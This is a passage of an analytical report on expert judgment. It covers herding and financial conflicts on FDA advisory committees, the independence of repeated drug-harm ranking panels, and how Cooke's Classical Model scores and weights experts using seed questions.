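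This model leaves out the discussion before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and attributes more than half of the fall in unanimity to broader discussion. Members who will not see each other's votes have more reason to question one another beforehand. After the change, members directed a larger share of questions to one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%), shared speaking time more evenly and covered a wider range of subjects. The table combines results from the two studies.

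| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes, raw (Newham and Midjord) | 48% | 29% |
| Unanimous votes, adjusted for drug, question and members (*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*) | 44.5% | 32.1% |
| Recommended and approved drugs that later left the market over safety or efficacy (same study) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, that later received one (same study) | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

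The bottom two rows suggest that the committees gave better advice after 2007 without becoming more reluctant to recommend drugs. But the newer drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to appear. After the analysis adjusted for this, the improvement in boxed warnings was still significant, but the difference in withdrawals, which is based on only 11 drugs, was not.

Every committee changed its rule at the same time, so there was no control group. Conflict-of-interest rules also tightened in those years, and the analysis could adjust only for measured changes. The claim about discussion is weaker still, because a difficult drug may lead to both a wide-ranging debate and a split vote even if the debate changes nobody's mind.

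*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices, found that people who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority under both voting rules. Simple herding would suggest the opposite. However, the analysis included only votes with at least one dissenter, so it excluded meetings where everyone followed the first voters.

### Financial ties

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Pham-Kanter compared the votes of 1,379 FDA committee members with their declared financial interests. Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with several ties showed no such bias, according to The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published her study. One explanation is that ties to competing companies pull in different directions. Another is that companies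 compete to hire the leading specialists, who may also be harder to sway.

The main confounder is that companies don't choose consultants at random. A firm may hire a cardiologist because she already thinks well of its drug, in which case she would have voted yes without the fee. She may also know more about the drug than the rest of the committee. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) makes this second point and tries to separate each member's skill from any bias associated with her ties.

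Other studies of members have produced weak or inconsistent results. A 2006 study by Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, found a "small" relationship between some types of conflict and votes, according to *Testimony of CSPI president, Peter Lurie, at an FDA listening session*. In Newham and Midjord's data, members who needed a conflict-of-interest waiver to take part were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote yes, which is indistinguishable from zero. But a waiver can cover ties to the sponsor or to its rivals, so any opposite effects could cancel out.

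*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviews 18 studies and likewise describes the evidence on committee members as mixed. It reports a much stronger pattern among members of the public who address the committees. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. If half of the speakers without ties were favourable, these ratios would mean that 75% to 86% of speakers with ties were too. Here too, a company may have funded people who already liked its product.

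The FDA may also be giving too little scrutiny to patient and consumer representatives' industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has paid less attention to representatives whose advocacy groups take drug-company money than to its scientific members. In Newham and Midjord's analysis, patient representatives were about 5 percentage points more likely than comparable members to vote yes. That could reflect industry money or patients' wish for more treatments.

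Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can deprive a panel of expertise. The transcripts study found that committees with larger declared conflicts had more varied discussions, possibly because the FDA tolerated those conflicts only in people with rare knowledge. A panel can keep that knowledge and reduce the risk of bias by letting such specialists give evidence but not vote or score.

### Status and seniority

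Burgman and colleagues also asked the experts at their workshops to predict how well they and the other participants would do. The experts agreed closely about who the best among them were, even when they had heard only one-minute introductions from each other. Experts' ratings of themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings others gave them. High ratings generally went to people with long experience.

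But those ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. No correlation between the two was statistically significant in any workshop, before or after discussion. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, or more accurate, with one slight exception.

Reputation may still have some value despite these results. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. After discussion, the better-regarded experts were more accurate in five of the six workshops, though in one of those five the difference was close to zero. The average of all six correlations, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18. This would explain only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, which is too little to justify choosing a panel by reputation.

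In a study of expert judgements about the Great Barrier Reef, Hemming and colleagues found no clear difference in first-round accuracy by age, title or employer. They found some evidence that people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had published none.

Experienced members may still be useful as dissenters. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues found in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (2022) that experienced members and talkative ones were more likely to vote against the majority. The biggest talkers often failed to sway these panels, contrary to Dalkey's fear that they would carry the group, although some may have talked so much because they disagreed. Newham and Midjord estimate that temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones (55% versus 38%), so a panel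 that meets only once may need more protection from herding.

### From drug votes to hazard scores

If a committee recommends a dangerous drug, the drug may later be withdrawn, but a score for a rare hazard may never be tested in this way. Even for drugs, withdrawals can't show that the FDA was wrong to reject a good drug, because that drug never reaches the market. Newham and Midjord estimated a 20% chance that a member's private evidence is misleading, but they inferred this from how much members agreed with one another. If all the members shared the same false belief, this method would wrongly imply that their evidence was excellent. A similar analysis of hazard panels would have the same problem, and there would be no withdrawals to reveal the error.

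This kind of herding should do less damage to numerical scores than to yes-or-no votes. If the three members in the earlier example had each announced a probability that the drug was safe, they would have said 80%, 94% and 80%. A fourth member could infer from the drop to 80% that the third had unfavourable evidence, and take it into account. But this depends on members knowing how good one another's evidence is, which they seldom do with a rare hazard. Newham and Midjord also calculate that voting one after another performs worst when members' evidence is imprecise.

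The findings on financial conflicts of interest are the hardest to apply to hazard ratings. When a panel votes on a drug, one sponsor plainly gains from a yes, whereas a risk score for floods or pandemics may affect dozens of companies and several ministries. Researchers would have to work out who gains from a low score before looking for biased members.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* advises panels to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments", an idea it takes from Urfalino and Costa. Delphi and IDEA break this rule by design, since both show members one another's numbers. A hazard panel could instead share members' reasons but withhold their numbers until everyone had made a final private estimate. Rowe and Wright's experiment on feedback gives some support for trying this, because reasons helped more than averages.

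## Repeat panels and comparisons with measured harm

Researchers have tested the reliability of the British drug-harm scores many times by putting similar questions to new panels. To test validity, they have compared the scores with counts of outcomes such as overdose deaths, but only for a few drugs and a few kinds of harm.

Nearly all these comparisons use correlations, which don't measure differences in the level of the scores. If a panel halved every British score, its scores would still have a correlation of 1 with the originals.

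### The repeat panels

Nutt led both the 2007 exercise and the first repeat, in 2010. Fifteen drugs were on both lists, and Nutt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between the two sets of scores. Some of the disagreement comes from the change of method.

A separate Dutch team led by Jan van Amsterdam asked 19 experts to score drugs by the 2007 method. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (Dubljević, 2018) reports that the team gave its experts fact sheets on the drugs and had them rate harm to individuals and to the population separately. The Dutch scores correlated at 0.87 with the 2007 scores, and with the 2010 scores at 0.80 for individual harm and 0.84 for population harm. Dubljević takes the 0.87 as a sign of both reliability and validity, but agreement between two panels is evidence only of reliability.

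The leaders of the British and Dutch panels then worked together. *European rating of drug harms* (2015), by van Amsterdam, Nutt and two colleagues, describes a two-day meeting of 40 experts, whom the organisers chose from the network of Nutt's committee. Nutt and Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst who co-wrote the 2010 paper, explained the method but did not score the drugs. The panel rated the same 20 drugs on the same 16 criteria as the British panel had in 2010. It gave alcohol 72, heroin 55 and crack 50, compared with 72, 55 and 54 in 2010. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.993.

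The individual scores agree even more closely than the totals. Only 27 of the 320 differed from the British ones, and on the four criteria for physical harm to users, all 80 scores were identical. Some matches were inevitable, because the worst drug on each criterion always gets 100 and many harmless drugs get 0. But experts with the same knowledge would normally differ by five points on some scores. Even if each score had a 95% chance of matching, the chance of all 80 matching would be under 2%. The organisers did not brief the panel on the British scores beforehand, but the scores had been in print since 2010, two of the 40 experts had helped to produce them, and a third had sat on the Dutch panel. It is hard to believe that the European panel worked out its scores independently.

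Later panels adapted the method to their own countries. In *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019), 25 experts scored 22 drugs in open discussion. *The New Zealand drug harms ranking study* (Crossin, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) used 23 experts. Nutt, Paul Gordon and Patrick Sharry co-wrote both papers.

The US panel met at Ohio State University in July 2024, and Broman and 20 co-authors (2026) published its results. Five local researchers picked the 17 members, partly from their own contacts. Phillips ran the meeting, analysed the results and drafted that part of the paper for a fee of $10,000. Fentanyl scored highest at 90, followed by metamfetamine (84), crack (83) and heroin (82), and alcohol was fifth with 73. For the drugs they had in common, the US scores correlated at 0.87 with the British scores, 0.85 with the European, 0.89 with the Australian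 and 0.72 with New Zealand's.

*Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes another panel that Phillips facilitated, using criteria he and Nutt had helped to adapt. Unlike earlier panels, it took the number of users into account on every criterion. Alcohol scored 79, and tobacco rose to second place with 45. Adjusting for the number of users had the same effect on the Australian scores, moving cigarettes from fifth to second.

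| Panel | Experts | Link to earlier panels | Criteria | Alcohol's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | Nutt's committee and two others | Nutt led both | 16, replacing nine | 1 |
| Netherlands, 2010 | 19 | Separate team | Based on the 2007 set | In the top four |
| Europe, 2015 | 40 | British and Dutch leaders | Same 16 | 1 |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | Nutt an author | 16 | 1 |
| Germany, 2020 | 101 and 36 | Separate team | Same 16, grouped into five | 4 |
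| New Zealand, 2023 | 23 | Nutt and two others from the Australian paper | 17 | 1 |
| Canada, 2026 | 20 | Phillips facilitated, Nutt advised | 16, with one replaced | 1 |
| US, 2026 | 17 | Phillips facilitated | Same 16 plus two | 5 |

Every panel in the table met after the 2007 scores appeared, and all but the first two met after the 2010 scores appeared. None of the organisers could therefore rule out that their panel members had seen an earlier ranking.

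### How shared organisers raise agreement

Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, compared the two British panels with the European, Australian and New Zealand ones. They noted that one senior author (Nutt, according to the author lists) took part in all five, and thought this had probably made the results more consistent.

An organiser can influence a panel without telling anyone what to score, by choosing whom to invite, which harms get their own criterion and how to explain an ambiguous one. At the US meeting, for example, some members thought that the harm to each user and the number of users should be separate criteria. Phillips replied that experts on earlier panels had considered both together, and the group kept combining them, which Caulkins and colleagues had criticised in 2011. If combining them distorts the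 scores, it distorts the British and US scores in similar ways and makes the two agree more closely.

To calculate the effect, suppose that each panel's score for a drug is the sum of the drug's true harm, an error that all the panels share because they use the same method, and an error of the panel's own. Assume that these three parts are unrelated and that their variances (a measure of how widely each part differs from drug to drug) are 50 for true harm, 40 for the shared error and 10 for the panel's own error.

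- The correlation between two panels is (50 + 40) ÷ 100 = 0.90.
- The correlation between either panel and the truth is √(50 ÷ 100) = 0.71.

If each panel used a method free of the shared error, the correlation between panels would fall to 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83, but each panel's correlation with the truth would rise to √(50 ÷ 60) = 0.91.

Experts may share an error about khat, a stimulant leaf that people chew mainly in Somalia, Yemen and Kenya. It ranked last for harm in 2007 and low on later lists. Dubljević reports that a critic, Parrott, objected, citing oral cancers, psychiatric distress and household budgets ruined by the habit. Few Western addiction specialists treat khat users. A second panel of such specialists would probably repeat the low score, and their agreement with the first panel would reflect the same lack of experience.

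Broman and colleagues argue that the high correlations between panels support the validity of the findings, which now rest on the judgments of more than 100 experts. But the members of each panel agreed on their scores as a group, so each panel supplies only one set of scores. The same person also facilitated several of the panels.

The US result counts against the idea that Phillips steers every panel to the same answer. Under his guidance, alcohol dropped from first to fifth in a country where fentanyl was killing people on a scale Britain had not seen in 2010. The ranking of psychedelics is harder to interpret. Mushrooms, LSD and ayahuasca took the bottom three places, and Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) lists four of the five organisers as staff or affiliates of the university's centre for psychedelic research. The earlier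 panels had also put mushrooms and LSD near the bottom, so the organisers' interests need not explain the result, but a panel from elsewhere would be better evidence.

### Raters who never met the panels

Surveys of German addiction physicians come closest to that. Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, who had no link to Nutt or Phillips, reported them in *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics to Users* (2020). The physicians answered questionnaires, with no facilitator or discussion. In the first survey, 101 physicians rated substances on five kinds of harm, from "not harmful" to "extremely harmful". In the second, a further 36 weighted the five kinds. The criteria still came from the British model, but the physicians made their judgments separately, and their disagreements remained in the data.

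The physicians' ranking agreed well with the European panel's, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The physicians put crack, metamfetamine and heroin in the top three places and alcohol fourth. They ranked nicotine 19th of 30, below magic mushrooms and LSD, whereas the European panel had put tobacco fourth and mushrooms last. Bonnet and colleagues suspect that their physicians underrated the psychological harm of nicotine.

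The German physicians rated crack as more harmful than alcohol on all five kinds of harm, including both kinds of harm to others. Alcohol would therefore have ranked below crack under any choice of weights, so different values do not explain why it lost first place. The physicians may have had a typical user in mind rather than the whole country. They also work in hospitals, where they see the worst cases of every addiction. When the organiser and format changed, alcohol still ranked among the most harmful drugs but no longer ranked first.

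The same team then gave the questionnaire to 100 patients in treatment for addiction. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* (Bonnet, Specka and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors and patients gave similar ratings to heroin, cocaine, alcohol, nicotine and cannabis, but patients rated methadone as significantly more harmful than the doctors did. Bonnet and colleagues suspect that the doctors were lenient because they prescribe methadone to treat heroin addiction. Over half the patients were in treatment for opioid use, so they were not neutral either. But doctors and patients know different things about drugs and have different reasons to be wrong, so their agreement on heroin is stronger evidence than agreement between two panels of specialists.

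Näslund and colleagues surveyed less knowledgeable raters. In autumn 2023 they asked final-year medical students at Umeå University in Sweden to rate how much 28 substances harm the user, and 110 replied. They gave the same survey to ChatGPT-4, then OpenAI's latest public language model. Heroin, crack and fentanyl were the three most harmful substances in both sets of ratings. The students ranked alcohol tenth, while the model tied it for fifth with methamphetamine and amphetamine, close to the expert panels' ranking of fourth. The students also rated LSD and mushrooms much more harmful than the model did, perhaps because of Swedish law and attitudes.

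The model's answers were therefore closer to the experts' than the students' answers were, but this adds little support to the experts' ranking because the agreement may not be independent. Näslund and colleagues point out that the model may have drawn on published expert assessments, including the panels they were comparing it with. The model's consistency is also weak evidence of reliability, because most of its 40 sets of answers came from conversations in which its earlier answers were still visible.

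### Checks against deaths and dependence

Nutt and colleagues compared the 2010 scores for drug-specific mortality with published toxicity ratios, which relate a drug's lethal dose to its usual dose, and found a correlation of 0.66 for 12 substances. They also compared these scores with British death statistics for heroin, cocaine, amphetamines, ecstasy and cannabis. The correlation was 0.98 when they counted every death certificate that mentioned the drug and 0.99 when they counted only those that mentioned no other drug. The scores for dependence had a correlation of 0.95 with survey estimates of how many users of tobacco, alcohol, cannabis, cocaine and heroin become dependent.

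These figures are impressive, but three of the four are based on only five drugs. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain they are. The usual method for calculating it, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, has three steps for a correlation *r* based on *n* drugs.

1. Convert *r* to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)], which has a roughly normal distribution. For *r* = 0.95, *z* = ½ ln 39 = 1.83.
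2. Calculate the standard error, 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). For five drugs this is 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for *z* from 0.45 to 3.22.
3. Convert both ends back to correlations, which gives 0.42 and 0.997.

| Comparison | Drugs | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratios | 12 | 0.66 | 0.14 to 0.89 |
| Deaths, any mention | 5 | 0.98 | 0.72 to above 0.99 |
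| Deaths, sole mention | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to above 0.99 |
| Dependence rates | 5 | 0.95 | 0.42 to above 0.99 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. At the lower ends of the intervals, the experts' scores would account for only 18% of the variation between drugs in dependence and 2% in toxicity. The data are also compatible with the experts being nearly perfect on both.

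Even these intervals may overstate the experts' accuracy. Fisher's method assumes a random sample of drugs and a bell-shaped spread of values, but Nutt and colleagues had to use the drugs that had data, and one of them, heroin, is far deadlier than the rest. Suppose experts score five drugs 100, 20, 15, 10 and 5 for lethality, and the drugs kill 1,000, 50, 100, 150 and 200 people. The correlation would be 0.96, even though the experts identified the worst drug but ranked the other four in exactly the wrong order.

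Specialists in addiction also know the death statistics. A match may therefore show that they remembered published figures, which is useful in an adviser but is little evidence of how well they judge harms that nobody has counted. The Canadian study has a similar problem. Crépault and colleagues note that their six most harmful drugs are in the same order as in a national study of what each drug costs the country. But their panel consulted data of this kind while scoring, and one member worked for the centre that published the cost study. The match also depended on a small difference between cocaine, which scored 18.98, and metamfetamine, which scored 18.88. Some members thought the panel had underestimated how many people use metamfetamine, and a higher estimate would have reversed the two.

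Nutt and colleagues' comparisons with measured harm cover drug-specific mortality and dependence, which together account for 10.8 of the 100 points of weight in the 2010 model. The comparisons do not test the other 14 criteria, including all seven for harm to others, which account for most of alcohol's lead. Researchers could test more of these criteria using police records of crimes and hospital records of injuries, but someone would have to decide how many of those a drug had caused.

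Data on harm could not test the panels' weights, which depend on how much each harm matters as well as on its size. The European panel judged the damage alcohol does to families to be four times as important as the crime heroin causes. The British panel had given crime slightly more weight than family adversities. Heroin users may commit less crime across Europe than in Britain, which statisticians could check. But counting burglaries and broken homes would not tell them how many burglaries are as bad as one broken home.

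Groups do differ on such questions. The table gives the percentage of the total weight that four groups put on each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | British panel | European panel | German physicians | German patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, to users | 19.7 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Psychological, to users | 17.1 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 28.3 |
| Social, to users | 9.0 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 23.9 |
| Physical and psychological, to others | 11.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
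| Social, to others | 42.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 | 12.3 |

The British panel gave social harm to others more than three times as much weight as the patients did. Part of the gap may come from the method, because people who divide 100 points among five headings tend to spread them evenly, while the panels built up their weights from 16 separate criteria. The rest reflects a difference in values rather than a factual mistake by either group. The gap also matters less than its size suggests, because the order of the drugs hardly changed for either the physicians or the patients when Bonnet and colleagues replaced the German weights with the European ones.

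## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Researchers could check the drug panels' scores against deaths and dependence only after the panels had finished, and only for a few drugs. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, devised a method that tests experts as part of collecting their judgments. Experts answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, and the analyst gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. Cooke called the method the Classical Model because of its links with classical statistics. Colson and Cooke count more than a hundred panels that have used it, in fields from investment banking to volcanology.

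### Seed questions and ranges

The *target questions* are the ones the client needs answered, and they have the same format as the seed questions. In a study of the North American Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe, nine specialists estimated the damage from invasive species that had arrived by ship. For the 13 seed questions, they estimated quantities such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, which government agencies published after the interviews. The target questions included what the 2006 figures would have been without these species, which nobody can observe.

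For each question, an expert states three values, or *quantiles*. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of lying below her lowest value, a 50% chance of lying below her middle value (the median) and a 95% chance of lying below her highest. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her probabilities are right, about one true answer in ten should fall outside the range between her lowest and highest values. If she answers ten questions, three or more true answers would fall outside it by chance 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time.

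The choice of seed questions matters a great deal. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask for forecasts in the same field as the target questions, and treat questions about the past from a neighbouring field as a last resort. General-knowledge questions are no substitute for questions in the experts' field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions but not on general ones.

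### The calibration score

The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each of the expert's four intervals. Let *M* be the number of seed questions, and let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers in the four intervals, from lowest to highest. The analyst then calculates

*D* = 2*M* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁ ÷ 0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂ ÷ 0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃ ÷ 0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄ ÷ 0.05)]

The sum in brackets is the *relative information* of the observed shares compared with the stated probabilities, which is zero when they match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent of one another, *D* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as *D*. It is a p-value between 0 and 1, and a very low score means bad luck is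 an unlikely explanation for the expert's misses.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers for expert A, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for expert B, who gives narrower ranges.

A: *D* = 20 × [2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)] = 0.89

B: *D* = 20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45)] = 15.0

A's calibration score is 0.83, the highest that anyone can get with ten questions. B's is 0.0018. (Hanea and Nane put a score like B's at around 0.01, but their own formula gives the lower figure.)

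Differences between high scores mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gives the same ranges as A but whose median is exactly right on four questions. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle intervals, which changes the counts to 1, 6, 2 and 1. Her score is therefore 0.39, less than half of A's, even though she knows more than A.

### Information and weights

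An expert can easily capture the true answer by giving an enormous range, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the panel's lowest 5% value to its highest 95% value, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. For percentages the span can simply be 0 to 100. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of this span that the expert's four intervals occupy, her information score is

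*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ *r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ *r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ *r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ *r*₄)

On a span of 0 to 100, an answer of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and an answer of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

An expert's weight is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. Otherwise, it is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. The table shows the weights if A's information score averages 0.55 and B's averages 1.15.

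| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight, no cut-off | Weight, cut-off at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 99.5% | 100% |
| B | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.5% | 0% |

B's narrower ranges double her information score, but she would need a score about 460 times A's to get the same weight. In Hanea and Nane's simulations, no information score exceeded 3.5 when experts gave whole-number percentages, and the highest was about 5.8 when they used one decimal place.

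The analyst then pools the experts' distributions using these weights. If A puts the chance that melting ice will raise the sea by more than a metre this century at 5%, and B puts it at 30%, equal weights give 17.5%. Performance weights without a cut-off give 5.1%, because A gets almost all the weight.

To choose the cut-off, a computer program tries each expert's calibration score as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the pooled answer the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. With a cut-off, an expert who answers many questions can maximise her expected weight only by stating her true beliefs. But the cut-off often leaves a single expert with all the weight. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) reports that this happens in about a third of applications, including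 its own 11-member panel, which estimated the effects of invasive carp in Lake Erie. Another member of that panel had a slightly higher product than the expert who received all the weight (0.68 against 0.65), but he fell below the cut-off, which depends only on calibration. Lowering it enough to admit him would also have admitted three others, and the wider pooled ranges would have reduced the product for the panel's answer to 0.36.

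### How well the experts did

Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, in which about 320 established specialists answered questions from their own fields. Only 87 of them (27%) had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Pooling the experts' answers corrected much of this problem, even without performance weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists scores for the same 33 panels, and the equally weighted average scored above 0.05 in 32 of them. An average of distributions covers every value that some expert thought likely, so one expert's overconfidence does less harm. But the pooled range may be too wide to help anyone make a decision.

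Performance weighting helps mainly by narrowing that range. Colson and Cooke tested both methods *in-sample*, on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information in all but one study. Its product was 3.4 times as high on average (geometric mean). Yet the performance-weighted answers passed the 0.05 threshold in 31 studies, one fewer than the equally weighted answers.

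Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts. They also looked at single best estimates. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true figure was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

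Across all the studies, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% improvement, but the errors shrank by 39%. Most of the gain came from combining the experts' distributions instead of averaging their medians, which doesn't require testing the experts. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted distribution. Compared with equal weights, performance weights reduced the typical error by only about 12%, and even that figure comes from in-sample comparisons.

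### The dispute over out-of-sample tests

In-sample tests favour performance weighting because the analyst chooses the weights to suit the questions used in the test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* makes this objection to an earlier evaluation of 45 studies, and adds that the evaluation judged the model by the model's own scoring formula. In a fairer, *out-of-sample* test, researchers hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest and see how well the pooled answer does on the held-back ones.

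Robert Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance. Lin and Cheng found that it had a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is biased against his method. Colson and Cooke illustrate this bias with the example of a coin.

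1. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. Ten tosses give five heads and five tails, so the experts did equally well and the pooled forecast is 50%.
2. The analyst holds back one tail. The remaining nine tosses have more heads than tails, so the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled chance of tails falls to 32%.
3. Holding back a head has the opposite effect. The weights therefore always lean away from the result that the analyst is about to test.
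4. Over ten tosses, the forecasts make the actual results only about 1% as likely as a steady 50% forecast would.

Unstable weights do some damage, but far less than Clemen's test implies, because the test is biased. To illustrate the damage, if ten new coin tosses came up heads five times, a forecast of 68% heads would have assigned that result half the probability that a 50% forecast would.

Eggstaff and colleagues instead tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions, and performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies. According to the carp paper, nobody yet knows the best way to run such a test. Analysts need enough questions for setting the weights to tell good experts from bad ones, and enough held back to tell the two pooling methods apart.

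Colson and Cooke (2017) chose to use 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten seed questions, that means trying all 45 ways of holding back two. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. But its average advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4. A sceptic could object that Colson and Cooke chose the 80% rule in the same paper that reports the result, and that other splits were less favourable.

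| Share of seed questions used to set the weights | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies won by performance weighting, out of 33 | 19 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 25 |

The later update largely answers this objection. Cooke and colleagues applied the 80% rule to all 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42. If the results of the first 33 studies stayed the same, it won in all 16 new ones, none of which could have influenced the choice of rule.

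Performance weighting's advantage still depends on how much one values narrow ranges. Out of sample, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for much more informative ranges, and even a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. That trade is reasonable for estimating fish stocks, but an official deciding how high to build a sea wall may prefer the wider range, because underestimating the worst case would do more harm than a vague answer.

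The results are less clear under other measures of accuracy. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared pooling methods on the 45 older studies, using the logarithm of the probability each method gave to the true answers. A Bayesian method almost certainly beat equal weights (a probability of 0.999), but it was not clearly better than the Classical Model (0.66). *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 6,864 expert estimates and found that the measures behaved differently. An expert's rank may therefore depend partly on which measure the analyst uses.

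### What ten questions can reveal

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two critics of the method, argue that ten seed questions are too few. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Hanea and Nane accept part of this criticism. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical panel and show that with ten, the chi-square approximation behind the score is poor. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), where the experts are language models, going from 5 to 50 seed questions per subject raised the panel's accuracy only from 85.9% to 87.4%.

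However, the differences between real experts are often very large. In the 33 studies, the best-calibrated expert's score was 890,000 times the worst expert's, on (geometric) average. Ten questions are enough to identify someone whose ranges keep missing, but not to rank the people who do reasonably well. This supports giving very poor performers little weight, but not giving all the weight to the top scorer.

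Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each seed question, they shuffled the answers randomly among a panel's members, which created imaginary experts with no consistent skill. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

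Related seed questions create another problem, because the calibration score treats each miss as separate evidence. Suppose four of ten questions concern melting at different glaciers during one exceptionally hot summer, and all four true answers exceed an expert's 95% values. If the other six answers fall evenly on either side of her medians, her score is 0.008, even though the four misses have the same cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score in this way. Earlier critics objected to the scoring rule and to the weights' sensitivity to the choice of seed questions, but according to the paper they did not consider this problem.

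### Two ice-sheet panels

In 2013 Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published a Classical Model study of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets might add to sea level. Ten experts answered 11 seed questions. The table gives Colson and Cooke's scores for three ways of pooling the answers. Global weights are described above. Item weights also vary by question, depending on the width of each expert's range.

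| Pooling method | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Global weights | 0.40 | 1.55 | 0.62 |
| Item weights | 0.62 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

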